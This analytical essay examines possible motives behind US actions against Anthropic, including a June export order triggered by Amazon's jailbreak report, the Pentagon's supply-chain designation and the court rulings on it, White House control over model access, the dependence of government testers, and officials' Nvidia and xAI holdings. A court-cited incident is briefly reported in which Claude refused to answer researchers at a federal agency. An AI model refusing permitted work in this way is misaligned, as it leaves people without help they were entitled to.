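The directive was also an abrupt change in policy. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an executive order that explicitly ruled out mandatory government licensing of AI models, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). Demanding that one company obtain a licence looks like an exception made for an enemy, but the new information from Amazon's warning, which arrived between the two decisions, could also explain the change.

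### A rival's commercial interest

Even if Amazon had selfish reasons for its warning, the warning may have been accurate and officials may have acted on it in good faith. An Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that some employees joked that their company had "snitched" on Anthropic.

A company trying to damage a competitor would probably hide its complaint from that competitor and avoid directing suspicion at the rest of the industry. Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak promptly, though Kahn wrote that it was unclear exactly when. They also report that Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the cyber abilities of all the leading models, not just Anthropic's. These details come at least partly from sources familiar with Amazon, who had reason to defend it. Amazon's later conduct is easier to verify. It stayed out of the talks between Anthropic and the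 government, then joined Anthropic, Microsoft and Google in drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity.

The likely losses also make a plot by Amazon less plausible. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) reported that the restrictions could hurt the long-term prospects of the whole US AI industry, because the developers' valuations depend on customers around the world. Anthropic was worth more in November than in June, but Jassy couldn't have known that would happen when he called. He may not have expected a shutdown either.

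Amazon had another commercial reason to speak up. Many other companies depend on the computers it runs, so a wave of cyberattacks would be expensive for it. If this was Amazon's motive, it was commercial but favoured caution, as the fear of costly accidents does in Tsoy's model.

At least five other companies called senior officials on 11 and 12 June, according to Axios, but their names aren't public. A competitor with no stake in Anthropic would have had more to gain than Amazon, but the callers can't be identified by who profited. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI released a new model within a day of the shutdown, and its shares closed 33% higher the following Monday, aicentral reports. Nobody has suggested that Zhipu had anything to do with the order.

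### Leverage over the company

The last explanation is that officials wanted Anthropic, and perhaps every developer, to need their approval. A person familiar with the matter called the order "a de-facto licensing regime" and told Axios that companies would no longer defy the White House. Kahn (2026), in *Fable and Mythos are back*, likewise concluded that the government was running an improvised licensing system while officially denying it. If officials wanted leverage, we would expect them to have asked for more than a repair.

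Anthropic did promise more. Its post of 30 June lists four commitments:

- Early access for government testers to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
- Quick reports to officials about serious jailbreaks and misuse.
- Staff and "a significant compute allocation" for joint research with the government.
- Work with officials and other companies on a voluntary security standard for the industry.

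These promises have value because early access would let officials examine a model's abilities before the public or foreign governments could use it. But Anthropic says the list combines new proposals with work it was already doing, and the executive order had already asked developers to voluntarily share models before release. Anthropic has also long said it wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, so it may have agreed to little that it opposed.

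Sincerely alarmed officials would also want these commitments. Suppose, with invented figures, that officials who wanted leverage would always ask for early access, and that sincerely alarmed officials would ask nine times out of ten. A request for early access would then raise the odds of leverage relative to alarm by only about 11%. A demand unrelated to cyberattacks, such as that Anthropic accept the Pentagon's contract terms, would be much stronger evidence of leverage. None of the four published commitments mentions those terms.

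A month after the June order, Kessler told Congress that companies now know his agency has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the executive order's voluntary process. His statement turns the June order into a threat to other developers. But officials could have acted out of alarm and noticed only afterwards how useful the precedent was.

### Records that could separate the explanations

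Of the possible explanations, a scheme by Amazon to damage a competitor fits the public record least well. Hostility also seems unlikely to have been the main cause, though it may have affected how long officials waited and whom they believed. The record doesn't show whether officials acted out of alarm or to gain leverage, and the same officials could have had both motives.

On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked for much of the missing evidence in a letter to Lutnick (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Their twelve questions included which technical evaluations supported the order, whether the department had judged all models by the same standard, and when anyone had first told Anthropic of a concern. They also asked for the factual basis of the finding of an unacceptable risk of "military intelligence end use", which they understood to be the legal ground for the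 order. Amazon's jailbreak report alone would hardly establish such a risk, so the government either had other evidence about foreign users or applied the rule too broadly.

Several kinds of document would help:

- **The government's evaluation.** Kessler testified that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, and he pointed to the Commerce Department's testing centre. Only about a day separated Jassy's warning from the 90-minute deadline. An evaluation from before 11 June that recommended restrictions would support the alarm explanation. One written after 12 June could only have justified a decision already made.
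- **The National Security Agency's request for controls.** Its date and stated reasons would show whether the agency feared cyberattacks or Chinese access, and whether it wanted the same limits on other developers.
- **Notes and call logs from 11 and 12 June.** These would identify the other companies that called and what they asked for. They would also settle whether Anthropic had a warning before 1 p.m. and whether anyone brought up the Pentagon dispute.
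- **Amazon's internal messages.** They would show whether the government requested the test, when Amazon told Anthropic, and whether anyone there discussed the effect on sales of competing models.
- **Drafts exchanged between 12 and 30 June.** If officials asked for concessions that had nothing to do with security, or held back approval after the new safeguard had passed its tests, that would be the best evidence of leverage.

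## Governments that buy, use and ration the models they judge

The National Security Agency wanted export controls on Anthropic's models even before the June order, and it had reportedly begun using one of them, Mythos, in April. Besides its interest in safety, an agency in that position wants the model soon, which gives it a reason to overlook faults that would cause delay. It may also have a reason to call the model dangerous if it wants to keep others from using it.

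Governments most want to restrict a model when it is more useful to them if few others have it. The NSA, for example, both protects American computer systems and breaks into foreign ones. Suppose a model can find many unknown flaws in widely used software. If everyone has the model, software makers will soon find and repair most of those flaws, and the agency can't use them to enter foreign networks. If only the agency and a few American companies have it, many of the flaws will stay useful for longer. The restriction also keeps the model from criminals, so an official who wants the restriction to help with spying can truthfully say that it protects the public.

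An official can have either interest without gaining money from it. A better tool helps a department do its job, and the public may benefit. But the official still has a stake in the outcome, because finding a model unsafe may mean having to do without it.

### A contract with two exceptions

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI signed agreements of the same size. The fullest account of the dispute that followed is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which draws on emails and sworn statements from both sides.

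Anthropic's terms for military users already allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without human control. Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these limits. The department had nonetheless given the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of checks.

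In autumn 2025 the department demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

The department argues that elected leaders and the officials they appoint answer to voters, Congress and the courts for how the military fights, and that a software company does not. The law already forbids some uses, and in the department's view a supplier that adds its own prohibitions replaces public decisions with private ones that it can change whenever it likes. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, also raised a practical objection. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call them in real time to request an exception, which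 a commander under attack might have no time to do.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he objects to a vendor keeping control over lawful military uses of its product once the armed forces depend on it.

Anthropic gave a different reason for each limit. It said that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes new things possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address", so a use could be lawful and still be an abuse. The claim about reliability is technical, and the developer probably knows more about it than its customer does. That claim would no longer hold if the models became reliable enough. How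 much surveillance to allow is a political question, which Congress has a stronger claim to answer than the department, and the department a stronger claim than Anthropic.

Amodei acknowledged that the department makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help it switch to another supplier. Both sides therefore accepted that the department could stop buying Claude, but they disagreed about what else it could do to a company that refused its terms.

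### The deadline and the designation

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires, to obtain Claude without the limits.

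The designation would treat Anthropic's technology as a hazard to the military, while the Defense Production Act would treat it as essential. These two positions are hard to reconcile, but both threats pressured Anthropic to give the department what it wanted.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, before the deadline had passed, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company, including work unrelated to defence. The written justification came later, in a four-page memo by Michael dated 2 March. Hegseth signed the formal decision on 3 March. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

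The military went on using Claude while it looked for replacements. It used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war, according to a CNBC report relayed in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). This continued use suggests that officials didn't expect Anthropic to sabotage them in the meantime. It doesn't prove that the concern was false, because an organisation that fears depending on a supplier can't always stop immediately.

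OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of the break. Altman said it reflected similar principles on domestic surveillance and the use of force. In a memo to staff that later leaked, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's "safety layer" as "safety theater", though as a competitor he had a motive to say so. If the department accepted the same limits from OpenAI, the limits can't have been its only objection to Anthropic. If OpenAI's contract only repeats what the law already forbids, the department got the clause it wanted and had a reason to treat the two companies differently.

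Anthropic risked much more than its contract. The two-year, $200 million agreement was worth about $100 million a year, roughly 2% of the company's 2025 revenue. But Anthropic estimated that the full restrictions could cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026, because contractors would have to drop Claude too. Amodei knew about the threat when he refused. His refusal is better evidence that Anthropic will risk revenue for a principle than the restriction of Mythos Preview, which cost less because the company was short of computing capacity. He may have expected to win in court, and the stand may have attracted customers and staff, but he couldn't have counted on either.

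### Two courts and two motives

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. A district court in San Francisco ruled for the company, and the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the government. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the appeals ruling at length.

| | San Francisco district court | D.C. Circuit |
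|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can create a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Must the supplier mean harm? | Yes | No |
| Why officials acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Outcome | Anthropic wins | Government wins, 2–1 |

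In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin had to decide whether officials had punished Anthropic for protected speech. Once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial motive, the government had to prove that it would have made the same decision without that motive, not merely that it could have.

Lin found that the government had failed. The department had worked under Anthropic's limits for two years without complaint, and nobody mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. The announcements attacked the company's "arrogance" and ideology. The government also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model regardless of its contract. If so, signing the contract wouldn't have removed the risk, so the refusal to sign can't fully explain the designation.

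By then the government had also stopped defending the main claim in Michael's memo, that Anthropic could disable or change Claude during an operation. The company has no access to a model once the military has installed it. The D.C. Circuit's majority, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, thought this didn't matter, because Anthropic trains each new version and the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

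The majority relied partly on two incidents, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary. In one, Claude had refused to answer researchers at a federal agency. Lin's order identifies the agency as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic fixed the problem. In the other, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Press reports identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Before the designation, Amodei told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

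Steptoe also explains that the judges asked only whether Hegseth's conclusion was reasonable and resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour because the case concerned national security. They didn't find that Claude was dangerous. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the law covered only hostile or deceptive acts. She warned that the next supplier would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

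The ruling the government won is better evidence that officials wanted fuller access to Claude than the ruling it lost. Lin, who ruled against the government, concluded that officials wanted to make an example of a critic. Katsas and Rao, who sided with it, concluded that officials acted because Anthropic had refused a term the department considered essential. That term would have given the military Claude without Anthropic's limits.

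Hegseth could have wanted both. His ultimatum on 24 February supports the appeals court's account, because he asked only for the clause and did so before Amodei's public refusal, though after weeks of press coverage. The breadth of the orders supports Lin's account, because forbidding a contractor to use Claude for work unrelated to defence wouldn't make any weapon more reliable.

The department may still exclude Anthropic from its own supply chain, but a permanent injunction blocks the broader designation and the related actions by other agencies (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government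 opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

Michael maintained his position on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's listing, telling CNBC that the company was "definitely" a supply chain risk, Freedom Bunker reported. He said its terms forbade battlefield management and weapons development, restrictions that go well beyond the two limits described in Lin's order.

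### Choosing who gets a model first

The Pentagon wanted to use a model without restrictions. In June 2026, other parts of the government began to influence who else could use the most capable models. The White House asked OpenAI to limit its forthcoming GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners that officials had approved, according to CNN's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (2026). A source said that both OpenAI and the administration considered the model "on par" with Mythos. Altman told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer", and that this was not the company's "preferred long term model".

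The US government asked OpenAI to restrict its next model before launch, the first such request it had made to an American AI company, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). The request came out of talks with the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices, which suggests a concern about cyberattacks. OpenAI agreed because it saw the limited release as a path to a public one. It also had reason to fear refusing, because the government had shut down Anthropic's newest models two weeks earlier.

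In July, CNBC reported, citing two unnamed sources, that the government now decided which organisations got early access to restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The White House replied that participation was voluntary. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the two companies had previously chosen the members of their own early-access programmes, Project Glasswing and Daybreak.

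Both accounts could be true, because the government could select a programme's members and still let them leave. Trump's June executive order also ruled out mandatory licensing, so officially no developer needs approval to release a model. In practice, companies' freedom depends on what happens to one that refuses.

In October, Michael was asked whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line, and he said they were (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). He cited the June order and said the controls came within two hours of Anthropic's refusal to withdraw a jailbroken model. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., so his timing can be right only if Anthropic refused after about 3:20 p.m.

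Michael is a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, the White House's AI task force, where he is responsible for relations with developers and how they report incidents. He also negotiated with Anthropic over access to Claude and wrote the memo describing the company as a risk. A developer has a reason to play down an accident if it must report it to an official who may also be negotiating a contract with it. If the official needs the developer's next model, he has a reason to accept its account or to use the accident as leverage.

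The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that no statute sets a threshold for these interventions and officials needn't publish their reasons or offer an appeal. It suggests that Michael's remarks could amount to jawboning, in which officials use informal threats to get what they can't order. Cato is generally sceptical of regulation, but the lack of rules also matters to people who want stricter controls. Without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether officials restricted a model because it was dangerous or because they wanted it for themselves.

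### How far access explains the decisions

Officials had something to gain from using Mythos. By April the NSA and NASA had reportedly started using it, and White House officials were discussing further work with Anthropic. Lin thought this was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. The government could answer that using a model to find software flaws is less dangerous than relying on it in battle. Michael drew a similar distinction in May, when he called Mythos "a separate national security moment".

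The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows signs of both leniency and restriction. Anthropic warned that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, but the department still insisted on a contract allowing any such use that the law permits. When Anthropic refused, the department declared the company a risk. The demand doesn't prove the department was reckless, since it might have tested Claude itself before using it in a weapon. But someone who had no use for the model would have had less reason to dispute the developer's warning.

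Officials' treatment of the developers roughly matched how much each had cooperated. OpenAI signed with the Pentagon in February and received a request in June, while Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and received an order. However, GPT-5.6 wasn't yet on sale, so officials could ask for limits in advance, while Fable 5 was already public when Amazon found the jailbreak. OpenAI also agreed to the request, so nobody knows how officials would have responded if it had refused. The pattern is only suggestive because it rests on two companies that differ in many ways.

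The department would probably not have made the supply chain designation if it hadn't wanted unrestricted use of Claude. It would have had no reason to demand the clause, so there would have been no refusal or public argument to prompt the designation. This holds whichever court was right about the department's motive. It doesn't make wanting unrestricted use improper, since buying useful tools is part of the department's job.

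The models might well have been rationed even if the government had no interest in using them. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview on its own initiative, citing the same danger of cyberattacks. The government's interest would be easier to detect in the choice of partners. Hospitals, banks and electricity companies near the top of the list would suggest an effort to protect the public, while a list dominated by intelligence agencies and their contractors would suggest that officials wanted the models for government work. A full list, with the date and reason for each approval, would help show which motive guided the choices.

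### The US testing centre

The Commerce Department's testing centre could provide a judgement less tied to the military's needs, but it has little money or stability. The centre, newly renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), receives $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Anthropic took in that much revenue about every two hours, on average, in the first nine months of 2026.

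The centre has also lost staff. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute is now the centre's acting director. Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that the June order was based on an evaluation, but outsiders can't check it because the centre has stopped publishing its research. Congress began asking in August why the centre had stopped.

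Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees will alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre influence and perhaps a larger budget. Both could happen, and a better-funded centre that couldn't publish its findings would still be useful to the officials who read its reports.

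The centre stopped publishing before the reported change, so the new arrangement can't have caused that. Secrecy can also be justified, because a detailed account of how to defeat a model's safeguards would help attackers. The centre could still name the models it tested, give its general conclusions, and say whether the developer fixed the faults it found. If it resumes publishing and criticises a company that the White House favours, that would be good evidence of independence.

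The White House might welcome a finding of low risk if it wants a product launched, or of high risk if it wants to control access. The Gujarat trial suggests guarding against both biases by preventing anyone with a stake in the result from choosing or paying the tester. A government testing centre with its own guaranteed budget and a legal duty to publish would come closer to this than one that reports to the White House.

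### Testers who need the developer's permission

Government testers also depend on the companies for access, because both the American centre and the UK's AI Security Institute examine unreleased models largely through voluntary agreements. A developer that dislikes a report can give testers less time with its next model, a weaker version of it, or no access at all. Testers who expect to need that access therefore have a reason to phrase a finding gently or to share it privately first.

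The UK institute has about eight times the US centre's budget, but money doesn't give it the power to make a developer hand over a model. The British government also has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with developers. In February 2025, on the day it gave the institute its present name, it announced a partnership with Anthropic to explore the use of AI in public services.

The evidence on whether this dependence affects findings is mixed. In May 2024 the UK institute reported that all the models it had tested were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, but it identified them only by colours, so readers couldn't tell whose models they were. In November 2024 the British and American institutes jointly reported that testers had got around the built-in safeguards of a named model, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in most cases. Access evidently didn't prevent the institutes from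 publishing an unwelcome result, though the model was already on sale and the finding didn't delay its release.

In September 2025 the American centre published a very critical evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Anyone could download those models, so the centre didn't need DeepSeek's permission to test them. This fits the idea that testers are harsher when they don't risk losing access. But the US government also had a national interest in criticising a Chinese rival, and DeepSeek's models may have been worse. A fairer test would compare reports on closed American models with reports on American models that anyone can download.

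Private evaluators face the same pressure, but METR still concluded that Anthropic had understated how quickly AI was speeding up its research. However, researchers can't tell from published criticism how many criticisms testers left out. They would need the drafts that testers sent to developers before publication and any changes the developers requested.

### Governments outside the United States

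Foreign governments have even less control over restricted models. When the US government eased the controls on Mythos 5 on 26 June, it restored access only for US organisations. A foreign government that hopes to be granted access has a reason to avoid offending either the developer or the White House, even if it has doubts about the model.

The European Union has legal powers that the British and American testers lack. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and can fine a developer that refuses. These powers took effect in August 2026. Because the Commission's testers wouldn't need a developer's permission, they could publish a harsh finding without losing access to that developer's next model.

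But the act covers models that companies put on the European market. A developer can probably keep a model beyond the Commission's reach by offering it only to approved American partners, and the US government can probably do the same by forbidding its export. European officials may then be unable to test the most dangerous models until the developer or the US government has decided that they are safe enough to sell abroad.

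## Officials' investments and the state's revenue from AI companies

Besides wanting AI models for their departments' work, some officials own shares whose value depends on government decisions about AI. Since 2025 the government has also claimed a percentage of the revenue from some chip sales to China and bought stakes in chip makers.

### Who has to stay out of a decision

Section 208 of the federal criminal code makes it a crime for executive-branch officials to take a substantial part in a decision that would directly and predictably affect their own finances, even if the decision is a good one. The interests of a spouse, minor child, business partner or outside employer count as the official's own, but those of an adult child don't.

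An official with such an interest can leave the decision to a colleague or sell the asset. Selling can bring a large tax bill, so the Office of Government Ethics may issue a certificate of divestiture, which postpones the tax if the official reinvests the proceeds in government bonds or diversified funds. The law also allows a waiver if the person responsible for the official's appointment finds in writing that the interest isn't large enough to be likely to affect the official's work.

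The ban doesn't apply to the president, the vice president or members of Congress. In 1974 the Justice Department advised that disqualifying a president could stop him from carrying out his constitutional duties, and Congress wrote the exemption into the law in 1989. Insider trading laws still apply to presidents. Several earlier presidents avoided the problem with a blind trust, whose independent manager buys and sells without telling the owner. NDTV reported that Trump hasn't used one. He disclosed about 21,000 securities trades in the first year of his second term, compared with 13 stock trades in Joe Biden's whole presidency, according to Issue One's *The Corruption Chronicles* (2026).

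Officials, including the president, must disclose any securities trade above $1,000 within 45 days, as Sludge's *Trump Bought Hundreds of Stocks the Day Before He Paused Tariffs* (2026) explains. They report the value as a range, such as $5,000,001 to $25 million, on the theory that this is enough to reveal a conflict without exposing their exact wealth. The forms also don't show who ordered a trade, and Trump has paid fees for filing late, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Bought Nvidia Stock*.

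### Trump's Nvidia shares and chip exports

Trump's accounts held between $615,000 and $1.3 million of Nvidia stock at the end of 2024 and between $12.5 million and $58 million a year later, according to a CNBC analysis reported in Mint's *Trump traded Nvidia stock 103 times in his second term*. The holding grew at least ninefold while Nvidia's share price rose about 40%, so most of the increase came from purchases. CNBC counted at least 103 Nvidia trades between January 2025 and August 2026, worth between $27 million and $97.5 million in total.

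Several trades took place close to decisions that affected the company. Most of the dates below come from CNBC, but those for May and July 2025 come from DeKleptocracy, an anti-corruption group whose findings appear in India TV's *Trump knew of Nvidia spying row a year ago*.

| Event | Nvidia trades in Trump's accounts |
|---|---|
| January 2025: Jensen Huang's first White House meeting with Trump | Bought $1–5 million two days before |
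| May 2025: repeal of a Biden-era rule limiting chip exports | Bought $1–5 million the day before |
| 23 July 2025: release of the AI Action Plan | Bought $1–5 million the same day |
| August 2025: Trump confirms that the government will take 15% of Nvidia's chip revenue from China | Bought $5–25 million a week later |
| 8 December 2025: permission to sell the more powerful H200 chip to China | Sold up to $1 million four days before, bought the day after |
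| May 2026: Trump's state visit to China with Huang | Sold $0.5–1 million five days after his return |

Someone who knew about the H200 decision in advance and wanted to profit from it would have bought shares on 4 December, not sold them. Accounts of the later purchases differ. DeKleptocracy reports a single trade on 9 December worth at least $5 million. According to Financial Express, *The Guardian* found at least three purchases in the days after the announcement, each worth $250,001 to $500,000.

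The White House says that independent institutions manage Trump's portfolio and copy indexes such as the Schwab 1000, and that neither he nor his family can influence the trades. The Trump Organization says the arrangement exists to "avoid even the appearance of a conflict of interest" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s accounts made 103 Nvidia trades worth up to $97.5M*). The administration also says that Trump's children run the trust that holds the assets. The claims that the children run the trust and that the family can't influence trades could both be true if the children appointed managers and left every trade to them. The management contracts would show whether they did.

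Some independent evidence supports the White House's explanation. *Trump’s 3,711 trades point to multiple stock-market strategies* (Lee, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the trades in one disclosure and found signs of several overlapping strategies, many of them based on indexes. On 23 July 2025 the accounts bought up to $5 million each of Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom, according to Engadget's *Donald Trump bought a bunch of tech stock*. A manager copying an index would buy these companies together because they are among the largest in the market.

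The size of the holding is also plausible for an index portfolio. Nvidia made up roughly 7% of the value of large US companies at the end of 2025, so a portfolio that tracked them would have had to be worth at least $180 million to include $12.5 million of Nvidia. Engadget reports that Trump made more than $2 billion during the period, so he could have invested that much.

But the White House's reply is only about who chose the trades, and Trump has a conflict of interest no matter who did. He signs his own disclosures, so he can know that he owns a lot of Nvidia stock and that a decision in the company's favour would make him richer.

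His administration's decisions have not always favoured Nvidia. In April 2025 it restricted exports of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia sold in China. Nvidia said this would cost it about $5.5 billion, and its shares fell 5% in late trading, Fortune (2025) reported. The administration reversed the restriction in July and allowed H200 sales in December, despite the concerns of senior national security officials, according to a critical report from the Senate Banking Committee.

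Policy therefore became more favourable to Nvidia as Trump's holding grew, but other influences could have caused the change. Transformer's *Not everyone’s happy about Jensen Huang’s direct line to Trump* attributes much of Nvidia's influence to Huang's personal relationship with the president. There are also reasons to loosen the controls that are unrelated to anyone's investments. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) criticises the administration's approach, but accepts that chips have reached China despite the controls and that the controls have encouraged China to develop its own.

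One report suggests that Trump's shares are not the explanation. According to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's summary of a *Washington Post* article, a former official told the newspaper that Trump had asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick three times to restrict exports of Nvidia's most powerful chips, and that Lutnick had resisted because he feared a trade war. If the account is right, Trump wanted the restrictions despite his shares, and the resistance came from Lutnick, who had none. However, the account comes from one unnamed person, who may have wanted to shift blame from Trump to Lutnick.

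Money from the United Arab Emirates creates a different kind of conflict of interest. India TV reports that four days before Trump's inauguration, the UAE's national security adviser secretly acquired 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. He also chairs G42, an Emirati company that later received approval to buy Nvidia chips. A Senate Banking Committee minority staff report lists the investment alongside decisions that helped the UAE. Every Nvidia shareholder gains when the share price rises, but this money went to the Trump family from someone whose company needed the US government's permission to buy chips.

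The sequence doesn't prove that money was traded for chips. The administration also wanted Gulf countries to build their data centres with American technology, so it might have approved the sales anyway. Trump has denied any conflict of interest over his investments, including the cryptocurrency company.

### Counting trades around decisions

DeKleptocracy found that in 2025 Trump's accounts made about 2,100 trades in 68 companies linked to AI. Of these, 1,143 involved chip makers, cloud companies and AI model developers. The group also reported that 159 trades took place within three days of an important policy decision.

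The group found 159 trades near the seven decisions, about as many as would be expected by chance. If 1,143 trades were spread evenly over the year, about 22 would fall in each seven-day period made up of the decision day and the three days on either side. That gives about 153 trades for the seven decisions. Counting only the roughly 250 days a year when markets are open raises the figure to 160.

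This comparison depends on two numbers that the published accounts don't settle. India TV names seven decisions but doesn't say whether they are the seven used in the count, or whether the 159 trades came from the smaller or the larger total. The smaller total seems more likely, because the group's figures for the wider AI industry on just two of the dates, 95 trades on the day before the May repeal and 93 on 23 July, add up to 188, which is already more than 159.

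If the 159 trades did come from all 2,100, about 282 would be expected near the seven decisions by chance, so 159 would be far fewer than expected. If the group used the smaller total but only five decisions, about 110 would be expected, and 159 would be a real excess. Some of the seven decisions were also close together in May. Two decisions in the same few days share most of their nearby trades, which lowers the number expected by chance. With the smaller total and six separate periods instead of seven, that number would be about 132.

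Even an excess of that size would mean little, because the accounts trade in large batches. Sludge reported that they made 327 purchases on 8 April 2025, the day before Trump paused his tariffs. If the managers always traded in batches of 50, an invented figure, chance would typically move the count by about 80 in either direction, depending on where a few batches fell.

The count is therefore no evidence that anyone timed trades around policy, but it doesn't rule it out either, because it gives a $2,000 sale the same weight as a $20 million purchase and ignores whether each trade would have made money. An investigator could learn more by comparing Trump's accounts with those of the managers' other clients. If clients who followed the same index bought the same shares on the same days, the managers' ordinary routine would explain the trades.

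The sources also disagree about Trump's Intel shares. DeKleptocracy says his accounts bought between $250,001 and $500,000 of Intel stock four days before he announced the government would take a stake in the company. Dagens' *Billions gone missing?*, which retells an investigation by *Fortune*, says accounts in his name began buying Intel several months after the government did. The original forms should show which is right.

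### The return of Nvidia's chief executive

Huang resigned in November 2026 after press reports about his relationships, including one with a woman whom US officials reportedly suspected of spying for China. Reuters had not confirmed that she was a spy, according to The Korea Times' *Trump bought up to $265,000 of Nvidia stock in September, disclosure shows*. Trump then said he had "convinced" Nvidia's board to rehire Huang and had given an assurance that there was no national security threat.

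Nvidia's shares rose more than 30% on the day Huang returned. CBS News' *Trump owned millions in Nvidia stock as he pressed chip giant* estimates that Trump's holding gained between $1.3 million and $14.8 million before falling slightly. Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, accused him of "using his power as president to benefit himself financially". The White House denied any conflict and repeated that independent managers control the portfolio.

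The gain was at most about 0.25% of Trump's fortune, which Forbes puts at more than $6 billion. Trump had other reasons to step in. He said that the country had to "protect our geniuses" and that Nvidia helps keep the United States ahead of China. He often treats the stock market as a measure of his success, and he told *The Wall Street Journal* that the market's response showed the decision was right. He might have called the board for these reasons even if he had owned no shares.

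His assurance about national security is harder to explain by the market alone. The *New York Times* reported that officials had briefed Trump on the intelligence about the woman in autumn 2025 and again in May 2026. He denies hearing about it before his trip to China in May. The intelligence agencies keep records of who received which briefing. If those records show that he had seen evidence of a threat, he gave the board an assurance that contradicted the evidence and raised the value of his shares. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said publicly that Nvidia should look outside the company for its next chief executive, so at least one member of Trump's cabinet didn't agree that the company needed Huang.

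### Appointees who are subject to the law

Unlike Trump, Emil Michael is subject to section 208. In March 2025, two months before he took up his Pentagon post, he disclosed a stake in xAI worth between $500,000 and $1 million. IBTimes UK's *Who is Emil Michael?* gives the dates that followed:

- **July 2025:** the Pentagon chooses xAI's Grok as one of four commercial AI tools.
- **18 December 2025:** Michael receives a certificate of divestiture.
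- **22 December 2025:** the department announces an agreement to put xAI's models on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform.
- **9 January 2026:** Michael sells the stake for between $5 million and $25 million.

Headlines put his gain at $24 million, which is the top of the sale range minus the top of the earlier range. The forms are consistent with any gain from $4 million to $24.5 million. They don't show how he acquired the shares, how he valued them in 2025 or who bought them.

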